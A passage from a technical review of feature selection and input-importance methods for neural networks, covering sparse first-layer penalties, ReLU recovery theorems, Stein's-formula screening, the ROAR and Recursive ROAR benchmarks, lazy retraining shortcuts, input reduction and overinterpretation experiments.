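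Dinh and Ho trained the networks with *proximal gradient descent*, which takes an ordinary gradient step and then shortens each column by a fixed amount, or sets it to zero if it is shorter than that amount. The experiment therefore tested networks that gradient-based training had produced, and it suggests that the method can work without a proof that training reached the exact minimum. But each network had only about 1,900 weights for 5,000 examples, so the experiment did not test interpolating networks. The plain group lasso's failures also don't prove that it is inconsistent, because Dinh and Ho chose the penalties by prediction error, which may favour keeping extra inputs. They describe the group lasso's consistency as an open question.

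They also added 13 columns of random noise to the 13 features in a dataset of 506 house prices and repeated this 100 times. The group lasso again distinguished poorly between noise and real features. On the original data, the group lasso kept all 13 features and the adaptive method kept 11, but nobody knows which selection is correct.

### LassoNet and Deep Feature Selection

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks*, describe two other methods that make the first layer sparse. One of them, LassoNet, adds a skip layer that connects the inputs directly to the output. A feature can take part in the hidden layers only if its skip-layer weight is non-zero, so shrinking that weight to zero removes the feature from the network. This is simpler than shrinking an entire column, but even a feature with no linear effect on the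 label must keep a non-zero skip-layer weight to stay in the network.

Deep Feature Selection (DFS) has a selection layer with sparse weights, followed by layers that approximate the function. Its theory relies on a *restricted Hessian* condition. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and conditions of this type require well-behaved curvature in directions that involve only a few parameters. They are difficult to check for a deep network. Dinh and Ho note that the curvature assumptions in some related theorems cannot hold if the network is larger than the one that generated the data.

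Du and colleagues object that both methods solve a highly non-convex problem by gradient descent, which may converge to an unstable local optimum. The results also depend on the architecture, and there is little theory for choosing one. A sparse selection layer does not remove either problem.

### Exact recovery in ReLU networks

Dinh and Ho's theorem doesn't cover the ReLU because of its kink, but Li, Wang and Ding (2023) cover ReLU networks with one hidden layer in *Provable Identifiability of Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks via LASSO Regularization*. They also allow more inputs than examples. They consider networks whose average squared training error is at most σ², the noise level, and search for the one with the smallest sum of absolute first-layer weights. They fix each hidden unit's outgoing weight at 1 or −1. Otherwise, training could reduce the sum just by shrinking the first-layer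 weights and enlarging the outgoing weights to compensate.

Suppose a sparse network of this kind generated the labels, the inputs are independent standard normal variables, and no two hidden units have nearly parallel weights. Then, with high probability, the solution matches the true network up to a reordering of its hidden units, with an error of at most c₁σ for some constant c₁. An irrelevant input's weights therefore have length at most c₁σ. If every relevant input's true weights have length greater than 2c₁σ, a cutoff at c₁σ selects exactly the correct set. The Lasso has a similar minimum signal requirement for linear models.

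The number of examples must exceed a constant times s³r¹³ log⁴(p/δ), where s is the number of non-zero first-layer weights, r is the number of hidden units, p is the number of inputs and δ is the allowed probability of failure. Squaring the number of inputs multiplies this requirement by at most 16. Doubling the number of hidden units multiplies it by 8,192, even if s stays the same. The requirement therefore grows slowly with irrelevant inputs but very quickly with network width, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not address wide networks. The theorem also applies only to the global minimum. In practice, they suggest gradient descent on a penalised version of the problem and cite experiments in which it came close to that minimum.

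Wang, Hua and colleagues (2022), in *Overparameterized ReLU Neural Networks Learn the Simplest Model*, proved recovery theorems for networks of any width. They study the network with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that fit the training data exactly. This network is the limit of weight decay as its strength goes to zero.

This penalty can switch off whole units even though it squares the weights. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights w by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weight a by the same constant leaves the output unchanged. Among these rescalings, ‖w‖² + a² is smallest when ‖w‖ = |a|, where it equals 2‖w‖|a|. The penalty on a unit is therefore proportional to its strength, ‖w‖|a|, rather than to the square of its strength, so weight decay acts on units much as the group lasso acts on columns.

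Wang and colleagues use this fact to turn the problem into a convex one. A ReLU unit is active on some training examples and outputs zero on the rest. A finite training set allows only finitely many of these activity patterns, and within each pattern the unit's output on the training examples is linear in its weights. Wang and colleagues give each pattern its own weight vector. If the network has enough units, the solutions of the resulting convex problem correspond to the global minima of the original network problem.

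Suppose the label is a noiseless linear function of d independent normal inputs, and the network has a skip connection that can compute linear functions. With more than 2d examples, the network with the smallest weights that fits them very likely computes the true linear function, however many hidden units are available. Linear regression needs about half as many examples.

The extra examples rule out a ReLU unit that matches a linear function only on the training data. If w·x is positive on every training example, max(w·x, 0) fits the labels as well as w·x, with the same penalty on its weights. But on a new input where w·x is −3, the ReLU unit outputs 0. With fewer than 2d examples, some linear functions are very likely to be positive on all of them, so the training data are not enough to distinguish those functions from their ReLU versions.

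In simulations with normalisation layers, Wang and colleagues needed about four examples per input to recover two ReLU units and about six to recover three. Their theorem for noisy linear labels requires far more, at least 1,024 examples per input. Most gene studies also fall far short of the threshold of two examples per input. With 7,129 genes, a study would need more than 14,258 patients, even if only one gene mattered.

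These theorems guarantee the recovery of units rather than sets of inputs. If the recovery is exact, irrelevant inputs have zero weight, so the weights identify the correct set. With noisy labels, however, the recovered weights are only close to the true ones. The penalty acts on a unit's whole weight vector, so nothing makes the weight of an individual irrelevant input exactly zero. The trained function would typically depend slightly on every input.

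This work comes closest to the over-parameterised case because it shows which exact fit weight decay would choose if training found the global minimum. Solving the convex problem would guarantee finding that minimum, but the number of activity patterns grows very quickly, and one hundred examples with ten inputs can produce about 3.8 trillion. The theorems do not guarantee that gradient descent on an ordinary network reaches the same solution.

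### Selecting features without training a network

Du and colleagues avoid the problem of optimisation by selecting features before they train any network. Their method uses *Stein's formula*, which finds the average second derivatives of an unknown function from its inputs and outputs. If the inputs are independent standard normal variables and the label is G(x) plus noise, then

average of y(xⱼ² − 1) = average of ∂²G/∂xⱼ², and
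average of y·xⱼxₖ = average of ∂²G/∂xⱼ∂xₖ for j ≠ k.

These averages form a p × p matrix, where p is the number of features. The row and column of an irrelevant feature contain only zeros. For a network, the general formula is

E[y·T(x)] = W₁ᵀ · E[∇²f(W₁x)] · W₁,

where W₁ is the first-layer weight matrix and f stands for all the later layers. For normal inputs with covariance matrix Σ, T(x) = Σ⁻¹xxᵀΣ⁻¹ − Σ⁻¹. The left side needs only the data and the distribution of the inputs, so the depth and width of the network do not matter.

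Du and colleagues estimate the matrix from the sample and calculate its leading eigenvectors, which span the same space as the rows of W₁. They keep the features with large entries in those eigenvectors. If y = x1x2, for example, the only non-zero entries of the matrix are the two that pair x1 with x2. Its leading eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 in those two coordinates, so the method selects both features.

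Estimating the whole matrix accurately takes on the order of p² examples, or about four million for 2,000 genes if we ignore constants. Du and colleagues therefore add a screening step, which repeatedly keeps only the features with the largest diagonal entries until few remain. If the inputs are normally distributed and further conditions hold, the number of examples needed falls to the order of s log p, where s is the number of relevant features. With ten relevant genes out of 2,000, this is about 76, again ignoring constants.

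The method has blind spots, because an average second derivative can be zero for a feature that matters. For independent standard normal inputs, the formulas give these results:

| Label | Entry for x1 alone | Entry for x1 with x2 | Selected from the full matrix? | Kept by screening? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1² | 2 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| x1x2 | 0 | 1 | Yes | No |
| x1 | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| x1³ | 0 | 0 | No | No |

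A purely linear effect has no second derivative, and the second derivative of x1³ averages to zero because its positive and negative values cancel. The theorems' assumptions exclude such cases. Du and colleagues recommend a different screening method for linear regression, but a label such as x1² + x2 would need both methods. Screening also discards features that matter only in combination.

For networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, Du and colleagues prove that the average second derivatives of f meet their main condition if the units' weight vectors are linearly independent and every outgoing weight is non-zero. A pair of units that computes max(x1, 0) − max(−x1, 0), which equals x1, violates linear independence because the two weight vectors point in opposite directions. Du and colleagues have no similarly simple test for deeper networks. Like knockoffs, their method needs the density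 of the inputs or a good estimate of it.

Computers find eigenvectors reliably, so in this case the selection theorem covers the answer that the procedure returns. That answer concerns the function that generated the labels, not a trained network. Du and colleagues then train a network on the selected features, but their bound on its prediction error again assumes that the network exactly minimizes the empirical risk.

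### Selection theorems from 2026

*Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks* (Tan, Liu and Lin, 2026) introduces DeepIn, a method that places a square matrix B in front of a network g, so that the prediction is g(Bx). Each row of B defines a learned combination of inputs, and each column corresponds to one input. DeepIn penalises the norms of the rows and columns as well as the weights of g, so training can remove inputs, combinations and parts of the network at the same time.

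Their theorem allows the number of inputs to grow exponentially in a power of the number of examples, but it requires strong signals. Every non-zero row and column of the true matrix, and every non-zero weight of the smallest adequate network, must exceed a constant times the penalty multiplied by the number of parameters in that smallest solution. A complicated function therefore needs stronger individual signals than a simple one.

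The theorem's definition of selection consistency is also weaker than the one used for risk-RFE. It requires the correct number of inputs, combinations and network weights, but does not require the selected inputs to be the relevant ones. A network that kept two irrelevant inputs in place of two relevant ones would satisfy the definition, though it would probably predict badly.

The theorem also requires any irrelevant parts of the exact minimiser to be large enough that deleting them reduces the penalty by more than it changes the empirical risk. This excludes the case of many tiny leftover weights. In practice, Tan and colleagues train with minibatch gradient descent and use thresholds to set small rows, columns and weights to zero. This is reasonable, but the theorem does not cover the resulting network.

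They compared DeepIn with DFS and LassoNet on simulated data with 200 inputs, repeating each experiment 50 times. The table covers the experiments in which the label was a sum of separate effects. It gives the average share of relevant inputs each method found, followed by the share of irrelevant inputs it kept.

| Method | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFS | 68% / 35% | 75% / 45% | 73% / 38% |
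| LassoNet | 86% / 21% | 97% / 58% | 82% / 20% |
| DeepIn | 96% / 1% | 91% / 9% | 96% / 6% |

DeepIn did best overall in a comparison that its own developers ran. It still often missed at least one relevant input, so these results do not show the exact recovery that selection consistency guarantees in the limit.

The method was less stable on real data. Tan and colleagues used 192 genes to predict cognitive test scores from 295 samples in a study of Alzheimer's disease. Over ten repetitions, DeepIn selected 139 genes on average, with a standard deviation of 44. Tan and colleagues reported the 64 genes that repeated runs had in common, and 14 of these had p-values above 0.05 in their significance test. With so few samples, the asymptotic theorem gives little reason to treat any one selected set as correct.

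Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Tensor Neural Network for Interpretable and Predictive Representations*, extended this approach to inputs arranged in a grid, such as the pixels of an image. Their model computes K weighted sums over the whole grid, then combines them with a nonlinear network. They prove that, under their assumptions, the method selects the smallest adequate K with probability tending to one. Selecting K does not identify which pixels matter, since a single sum may involve every pixel.

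Their signal condition requires that no model with fewer sums comes close to the true function on the training examples. As written, it lets the smaller model combine its sums with any measurable function, however jagged. With continuous inputs, a single weighted sum will normally give every training example a different value, and a jagged function of that value can reproduce the true function at all those points. The condition therefore fails whenever the true number of sums is two or more. Restricting the smaller model to smooth functions, or measuring its error over the whole population, would avoid this problem, but the proof would then have to work under the new condition.

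Chen and colleagues trained the networks with RMSProp, a variant of gradient descent, and kept whichever of ten checkpoints had the lowest validation error, so the resulting network need not be at a minimum of the training objective. They ran six simulations with a true K between 4 and 6. The version of the method tuned for selection chose a median K that was exactly right in one simulation and within two of the true value in the others. The version tuned for prediction chose a median K that was exactly right in three simulations, but it chose a median of 12.5 in one where the true K was 4.

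### What a zero column guarantees

Sparse training guarantees that the network it returns cannot depend on a feature whose first-layer column is exactly zero. This requires no assumptions about the data or the optimiser, and anyone can check for zero columns by reading the weights. The guarantee held even for the networks in Dinh and Ho's experiment that had dropped a relevant input, since they did not use that input.

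Gradient descent with ordinary weight decay rarely produces columns of exactly zero, but proximal gradient descent does. Setting columns with small norms to zero after training also works, but it changes the network's function, so its accuracy needs to be measured again. The guarantee covers only the sparse network, not an earlier one trained without a sparsity penalty.

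## What have elimination experiments on deep networks shown?

When a network has no zero columns, researchers can instead remove inputs and measure the effect. Some train a new network after the removal, which measures predictive relevance. Others keep the original network, which comes closer to measuring functional dependence but requires running the network on inputs unlike any in its training data.

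### Removing pixels and retraining

Many methods score the pixels of an image by their importance to a network's prediction. An obvious check is to blank out the highest-scoring pixels and see whether accuracy falls. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out that it might fall only because the network has never seen images with holes in them. Their benchmark, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), therefore trains new networks on images with the same kind of holes:

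1. Train a network and score every pixel of every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images, and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Compare this with the accuracy after replacing the same share of pixels at random.

Unlike RFE, ROAR scores the pixels only once, removes the highest-scoring ones first, and removes different pixels from each image. If the scores identify the important pixels, accuracy should fall further than it does after random removal. Hooker and colleagues considered RFE impractical for images.

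"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" tested 18 methods of scoring pixel importance with ResNet-50, a standard image network, and trained five networks on each altered dataset. Removing pixels at random reduced accuracy surprisingly little.

| Dataset | Accuracy on whole images | Accuracy with 90% of pixels removed at random |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.7% | 63.5% |
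| Food 101 | 84.5% | 68.4% |
| Birdsnap | 66.7% | 38.1% |

Removing 90% of the pixels at random from ImageNet images cut a network's accuracy by about 76 points, to 0.5%, when the network was not retrained. A network retrained on the altered images lost only about 13 points, so missing information accounted for that much of the drop. The rest occurred because the original network had not been trained on images that looked like these.

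Three popular scores did worse than random removal at almost every level: the plain gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, integrated gradients (which average the gradient along a path from a black image to the real one) and guided backpropagation (which discards negative signals while computing the gradient). The one exception was guided backpropagation with 10% of the pixels removed, which did slightly better than random on all three datasets. The table gives ImageNet accuracy after retraining, including a reverse test that keeps only the top-ranked pixels.

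| Ranking | Top 90% removed | Only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% | 63.6% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% | 70.4% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% | 63.3% |
| VarGrad | 10.4% | 53.4% |

According to this table, the bottom 10% of pixels by integrated gradients are more useful than a random 10%, and so are the top 10%. One likely reason is that Hooker and colleagues ranked the pixels by signed score, which puts strongly negative pixels at the bottom even though they may matter a great deal. When they squared the scores before ranking, all three methods did slightly better than random. The poor result is therefore partly due to ranking by signed score.

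SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad make 15 noisy copies of an image and score the pixels in each copy. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared scores, and VarGrad takes the variance of the scores. Removing the pixels they rank highest destroyed most of the information in the images. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tend to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove scattered pixels, which are easy to fill in from their neighbours. This bunching would also explain why the top 10% of pixels by VarGrad carried less information than a random 10%, because pixels close together largely repeat one another.

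Other experiments support this explanation. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 and found that when integrated gradients, guided backpropagation or a Shapley-based method chose which pixels to remove, accuracy did not drop until 70% were gone. The methods with the smoothest maps scored best, and smoothing another method's map raised its score to match theirs. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), whose current version appeared at a 2026 interpretability workshop, reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and the related metric ROAD. Blurring a map adds no information about the network, so a benchmark that rewards blurring is partly measuring how thoroughly the removed pixels erase a region.

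### Ranking again after each removal

ROAR can also mislead when inputs are redundant. Suppose a film review contains both "great" and "loved", and a network uses only "great". A correct score ranks "great" first. But once that word is removed, a retrained network can learn to use "loved", so accuracy stays high and the correct score looks worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is removed, and suggested looking for a sudden drop at higher levels of removal.

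Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) solved this with recursion in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. Their Recursive ROAR masks the 10% of tokens ranked most important in each text, retrains the network, scores the remaining tokens with the new network, masks another 10%, and so on. It replaces each selected token with a special mask token instead of deleting it, so the text stays the same length.

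The first test of Recursive ROAR used an artificial problem devised by Hooker and colleagues, with 16 features, four of which carry the same signal. With the weights of a linear model as importance scores, Recursive ROAR gave the same performance curve as removing the four informative features first, while ranking the features only once did worse.

They then used eight text datasets and two kinds of network: a recurrent network with attention, which learns a weight for each word, and RoBERTa, a transformer with 125 million parameters. Recursion changed the results most clearly on medical records labelled for diabetes, which average more than 2,000 tokens and repeat much of their information. On these records, gradient scores appeared no better than random with a single ranking, but did much better than random for both networks with re-ranking.

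Madsen and colleagues compared methods by measuring the area between the accuracy curves for random and ranked removal. A value of 100% would mean the first removal destroyed all the useful information, and a negative value means the ranking did worse than random.

| Dataset | Score | Recurrent network | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes records | Gradient | 57% | 58% |
| | Integrated gradients | 11% | 26% |
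| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Gradient | 19% | 51% |
| | Integrated gradients | −14% | 57% |
| Synthetic questions (bAbI-3) | Gradient | 73% | 34% |
| | Integrated gradients | 26% | −28% |

No method was best in every case. On the sentence pairs, integrated gradients were worse than random for one network and the best method for the other. This difference is far larger than the variation between random seeds. The reversal on bAbI-3 is much less certain because RoBERTa's results there varied widely. Still, a score that passes the test on one network and task may well fail on another.

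The number of inputs removed at each step also matters, as it did for genes, because removing them one at a time eliminates redundant copies that removing a large block leaves behind. On bAbI-3, masking about 30 tokens at once, chosen by gradient, left RoBERTa with an accuracy of about 65%. Masking only ten tokens, one at a time with retraining and re-ranking, left it with about 30%.

### Which model does retraining test?

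The main objection to all these experiments is that the retrained network is a different model. *GANMEX* (2020) argues that ROAR mostly measures how well a method finds the key features of the dataset, since it scores retrained networks and never the original one. Madsen and colleagues accept this for their own version of ROAR, which they say tests an architecture rather than a particular trained network.

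Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy drops after inputs are removed, the original network very probably used them. This is convincing when the drop is large. Networks trained without the 90% of pixels ranked highest by VarGrad reached only 10% accuracy on ImageNet. Unless their training went badly wrong, no rule using only the remaining pixels comes near the original network's 77%, so that network must use some of the removed pixels. But the argument doesn't identify which ones. If accuracy does not drop, the experiment doesn't show whether the original network used the removed pixels.

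A second objection, noted in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019), is that the retrained network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. Suppose every image shows a bright square on a textured background, on the left for one class and on the right for the other. A perfect score marks the square, and ROAR replaces it with grey. The grey patch is still on the left or the right, so the retrained network can classify every image correctly, and the perfect score appears to have failed.

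Masking can also reveal the label in text. The importance scores are computed for the true label, so a method may mask "bad" in negative reviews, where it supports the label, and leave it in positive ones. Any "bad" that remains then signals a positive review. Madsen and colleagues saw this effect on bAbI-3, where RoBERTa's accuracy rose slightly when they had masked 60% of the tokens. Re-ranking helps somewhat, because the next round can find the new cue and mask it.

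They argue that this leakage can only make a score look worse than it should. That is right for tests that remove the important inputs, because extra information can only help the retrained network. But in tests that keep the important inputs, leakage makes those inputs look more informative than they are.

### Approximating the retrained network

For tabular data, the obvious experiment is to retrain the network without each feature in turn (leave-one-covariate-out). With p features, one round of elimination requires training p + 1 networks.

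A faster alternative to retraining is to replace the feature with its mean and test the original network again. Gao, Stevens and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks*, calculated how much error this can introduce. Suppose the label is linear in the features, and feature j has weight β and variance 1. Replacing it with its mean raises the squared-error risk by β². If the feature has a correlation of ρ with one other feature and none with the rest, retraining without it raises the risk by only β²(1 − ρ²), as in the earlier example. With a weight of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.9, the increases are 2.25 and 0.43. Using the mean therefore exaggerates the feature's predictive relevance by a factor of about five, because the original weights cannot adjust.

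Gao and colleagues let the weights adjust without training a new network:

1. Train one network h with all the features.
2. Fill in the mean of feature j throughout the training data, and record the network's error eᵢ on each example.
3. Compute the gradient gᵢ of the output with respect to the weights, for each altered example.
4. Find the change in weights ω that minimises (1/n) Σ (eᵢ − ω·gᵢ)² + λ‖ω‖².
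5. Add ω to the weights, and compare the loss with the original network's on held-out data.

The fourth step is a linear regression with a penalty on squared weights, so it can be solved exactly. It relies on the same linear approximation as lazy training, but starts from trained weights. Gao and colleagues found that starting from random weights was much less accurate. Under their assumptions, which include a wide network and a large enough penalty, the error in the estimated importance shrinks at a rate of 1/√n.

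In a simulation with 1,000 examples and four features, the shortcut took 0.6 seconds on average and retraining took 7.5. The two methods' 95% confidence intervals were about equally reliable. Another experiment predicted winter rainfall in the southwestern United States from ten ocean temperature indices, some nearly collinear. Replacing removed indices with their means drastically overestimated the importance of two El Niño indices, while the shortcut came close to retraining. When up to 99% of 220 separate ocean temperatures were removed, the shortcut again tracked retraining closely and took 1.8 seconds, compared with 3.2 for retraining. This was an easier test because the order of removal hardly affected the retrained network's error.

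Singh, Pennella and colleagues (2026) extended the shortcut to yes-or-no labels in *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification*. They tested it by training a network to tell handwritten eights from nines and removing parts of the image.

| Region removed | Mean filled in | Shortcut | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | 1.050 | 0.129 | 0.075 |
| Small square where the loop of the 8 closes | 0.119 | 0.031 | 0.029 |

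The numbers are increases in loss. The shortcut's estimate was nearly exact for the small square but 72% too high for the bottom half, where the weights have to change more. Filling in the mean gave an estimate 14 times too high. The results for the top half are unclear because the paper gives two incompatible figures, 0.034 and 0.005, and describes only the first as significant.

The gain in speed is also smaller once the search for the penalty λ is counted. The final update took about 4.5 seconds and retraining took 11 to 25, but the 4.5 seconds excludes the 30 fits used to choose λ. If every region needs its own penalty and each of those fits takes as long as the final one, updating is slower than retraining.

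Singh and colleagues also turned the importance estimate into a significance test. In simulations with 5,000 examples, the test detected each of nine relevant features in at least 96% of runs and wrongly selected an irrelevant one in about 5%, the intended rate. The theory behind the test requires the number of weights to grow more slowly than √n/log n, where n is the number of examples. For 5,000 examples that is about 8, but the simulated network had around 3,000 weights, and Singh and colleagues say their analysis does not cover over-parameterised networks. The theorem also does not establish the 5% error rate seen in the simulations. The best models with and without an irrelevant feature are identical, so the variance in the theorem is zero and the normal approximation gives no error rate for the test.

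Gao and colleagues suggest an even simpler shortcut, continuing to train the original network briefly on the altered data. On images of handwritten digits, a single step gave almost the same accuracy as full retraining and was five times faster, but they have no proof that this works in general.

All these shortcuts estimate what a retrained network would do. Other experiments leave the original network's weights alone.

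### Reducing a question to one word

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018), Feng, Wallace and colleagues applied backward elimination to single sentences. Their method, input reduction, deletes the word that matters least to the network's confidence, rescores the remaining words, and repeats as long as the prediction stays the same. It resembles RFE, except that it works on one example at a time and never retrains the network. To find the shortest reduction, they kept several candidates at each step instead of one.

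The experiments used three tasks: finding the answer to a question in a paragraph, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering a question about a picture. On average, the networks still gave their original answers when only 2.3, 1.5 and 2.3 words remained, respectively. For example, a network read a paragraph about Nikola Tesla and correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" It gave the same answer when the question was cut to "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

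Unlike the models, people did much worse with the reduced versions. Their score on the paragraph questions fell from 81% to 32%, and their accuracy on the picture questions fell from 76% to 41%. When Feng and colleagues paired a reduced sentence with one cut to the same length by removing words at random, people chose each almost equally often.

The order of removal was often strange from the start. In a question about where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, the first word removed was "Broncos". The paragraph described where two teams had practised, so the shortened question had no clear answer, but the network's answer and confidence hardly changed. Importance scores also shifted abruptly. In another question, removing a single unimportant word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important, a shift that would not have been visible if the words had been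 ranked only once, in the full sentence.

Feng and colleagues attribute the fragments to overconfidence. Training rewards a network for confident answers on real sentences but doesn't teach it to have low confidence on nonsense.

A simpler explanation may apply in some cases. The paragraph and the picture stayed intact throughout, and a network may give the same answer to almost any question about a given paragraph. The word "did" would then just happen to be the word left, and the network would barely be using the question. Under either explanation, it would be a mistake to conclude that the network relies on the word "did".

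### Small sets of pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, did the same with images. On CIFAR-10, they replaced pixels one at a time with the average colour, each time choosing the pixel whose loss reduced the network's confidence least. The smallest set of remaining pixels that kept the confidence above 99% contained, on average, less than 5% of the image, or about 50 of its 1,024 pixels.

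Testing every pixel would take too long on ImageNet, so Carter and colleagues used gradients to remove pixels in batches. An Inception network stayed at least 90% confident with only 9% of the pixels on average. Many of these pixels lay near the borders of the image, away from the object. For a pizza, they traced the plate and the table, and for a traffic light, they showed sky. Carter and colleagues call this *overinterpretation*, meaning that a network is confident in a class based on parts of an image that look meaningless to people.

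The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for three networks, using the last 5% of pixels to survive elimination.

| Training images | Test images | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | Whole | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| Whole | Selected 5% | 92.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| Whole | Random 5% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

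Four people who tried to classify the selected pixels averaged 19% accuracy. The original networks were slightly more confident about these pixels alone than about the whole images.

Carter and colleagues conclude from the fourth row that the selected pixels contain real statistical signals that also hold for new images. On ImageNet, a network trained on a selected 10% of the pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with about 77% for the original network on whole images. Hooker and colleagues' networks reached 63.5% with a random 10% of the pixels, which makes the 71.4% less remarkable.

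Leakage could also explain part of this. The original network receives each whole test image before the procedure decides which pixels to keep, so the positions of the kept pixels may reveal the network's prediction. Carter and colleagues selected pixels to preserve the predicted class rather than the true one, so the true label doesn't enter the selection when the network is wrong. But ResNet20 is right 92.5% of the time, so a new network that only decoded ResNet20's predictions from the pixel positions would also reach 92.5%. Training a network on the positions alone, with the colours removed, would show how much they reveal.

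The selected pixels were also of little use to other networks trained on whole images. One ResNet18 classified its own fragments with 94.8% accuracy. A second ResNet18, which differed only in its random seed, reached 25.8% on the same fragments, and the two other architectures reached 29.2% and 27.5%. So high accuracy on these fragments depends largely on using the network that selected them.

### Reliance, or behaviour on strange inputs?

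A confident prediction from 50 pixels shows how the network responds to an image that is 95% grey, but its implications for whole images are less clear.

Testing whether a feature is enough to preserve a network's output is different from testing whether removing it changes the output. Suppose a network computes f(x) = max(x1, x2), both features equal 1, and the fill-in value is 0. Keeping only x1 or only x2 leaves the output at 1, and so does removing either one from the full input. Elimination would end with one of them, depending on how it breaks ties. In Carter and colleagues' experiment, the pixels selected for ResNet20 clustered along the bottom edge of the image only because of the tie-breaking rule. Their batch method produced a different pattern on the same dataset. Both sets of pixels keep the network confident, so neither can be called the only set it uses.

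The experimenter also chooses the value that replaces a removed input, and even an average can be very unusual in context. For example, if x1 and x2 are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, and x1 is 2, then x2 has a conditional mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.44. Replacing x2 with its overall mean of 0 puts it about four standard deviations below that conditional mean. Similarly, a grey pixel is out of place in a white shirt, and a network may treat its outline as an edge. Deleting a word requires no replacement value but leaves an unnatural sentence.

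A set of pixels may preserve the model's decision when the other pixels are filled with one value but not when they are filled with another. Carter and colleagues' pixels are therefore not strictly a sufficient set, which must preserve the decision whatever values the other pixels take.

Some of their results suggest that the fragments matter for real images. At every confidence threshold, the networks needed fewer pixels to stay confident on images they had misclassified than on images they had classified correctly. One would expect the opposite from confidence alone, since the networks were less confident about the misclassified images to begin with. This result is consistent with the idea that small, meaningless patterns cause some of the errors, but it does not prove it.

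For a whole image, a more direct test is to change only the selected pixels. If the prediction changes, the network's output depends on them. This test also needs a replacement value, but it disturbs 5% of the image instead of 95%.

### Training networks to accept missing inputs

If the problem is that networks have never seen inputs with gaps, training on such inputs may help. Carter and colleagues tried *input dropout*, which blanks out a random 20% of the pixels in every image during both training and testing. For ResNet18, accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell from 95.2% to 94.2%, but accuracy on images with blur, noise and other corruption rose from 75.1% to 80.4%. The network also needed more pixels to reach a given confidence. Averaging the predictions of several networks also increased the number of pixels needed, probably because the same pixels have to produce high confidence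 in all the networks.

Feng and colleagues trained their networks further to be uncertain about the reduced sentences. Accuracy on full sentences barely changed, and the average length of a reduced question about a paragraph rose from 2.3 words to 5.0. The average rose less on the other two tasks, to 2.2 and 2.9 words.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) makes the elimination test part of the model's design. It fine-tunes a language model on texts with masked tokens, so that a masked text is a normal input. The test then follows Recursive ROAR but uses the same model throughout. It scores the tokens, masks the most important 10%, scores the rest again and repeats. A separate statistical check at each step tests whether the masked text still resembles the training data, because a text missing its most important words may look quite different from one with random gaps.

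This removes the computation needed for retraining and the objection that retraining tests the wrong model. It also works on a single text, whereas Recursive ROAR needs a whole dataset. Avoiding retraining matters for large models. Madsen and colleagues already expected repeated fine-tuning to be difficult for T5, and the largest network in their experiments, RoBERTa, is tiny by 2026 standards.

Masked training also changes what the model does. In the copied-feature example, a network trained well on masked inputs learns to use x2 whenever x1 is masked, so masking either copy alone doesn't hurt its performance. Elimination results for this network will therefore tend to agree with predictive relevance, even without retraining. But they describe only the masked-trained model, so fine-tuning an existing network on masked inputs doesn't show what the original network relied on.

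## Can a fixed network's dependence on its inputs be established with a guarantee?

An elimination experiment that leaves the network unchanged tests it on a limited number of altered examples, and other examples might give a different result. But anyone with a copy of the trained network can run it on as many examples as they like and read its weights. Both can be used to prove some things about which inputs the network uses.

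### Elimination on the network's own outputs

The smallest change that adapts RFE to a fixed network f is to replace every label with f's output. Each round then trains a second model, called a *surrogate*, to predict f's output from the remaining features.

Let S be the set of retained features and X_S their values. Under squared loss, the risk of any surrogate g that uses only these features splits into two parts:

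E[(f(X) − g(X_S))²] = E[Var(f(X) | X_S)] + E[(E[f(X) | X_S] − g(X_S))²].

We can derive this by writing m for E[f(X) | X_S], the average output given the retained features, and splitting f − g into (f − m) + (m − g). When we square the sum, the cross term averages to zero because, given X_S, m − g is constant and f − m has mean zero. The risk is therefore E[(f − m)²] + E[(m − g)²]. The first term does not involve g, and the second is zero when g equals m. So the best surrogate is E[f(X) | X_S], and its error is E[Var(f(X) | X_S)], the variation in the output that the retained features leave unexplained.

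For example, let x1 and x2 be independent, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let f(x) = x1(2 + x2), which has variance 5. The best prediction from x1 alone is 2x1, with a mean squared error of 1. The best prediction from x2 alone is 0, with a mean squared error of 5.

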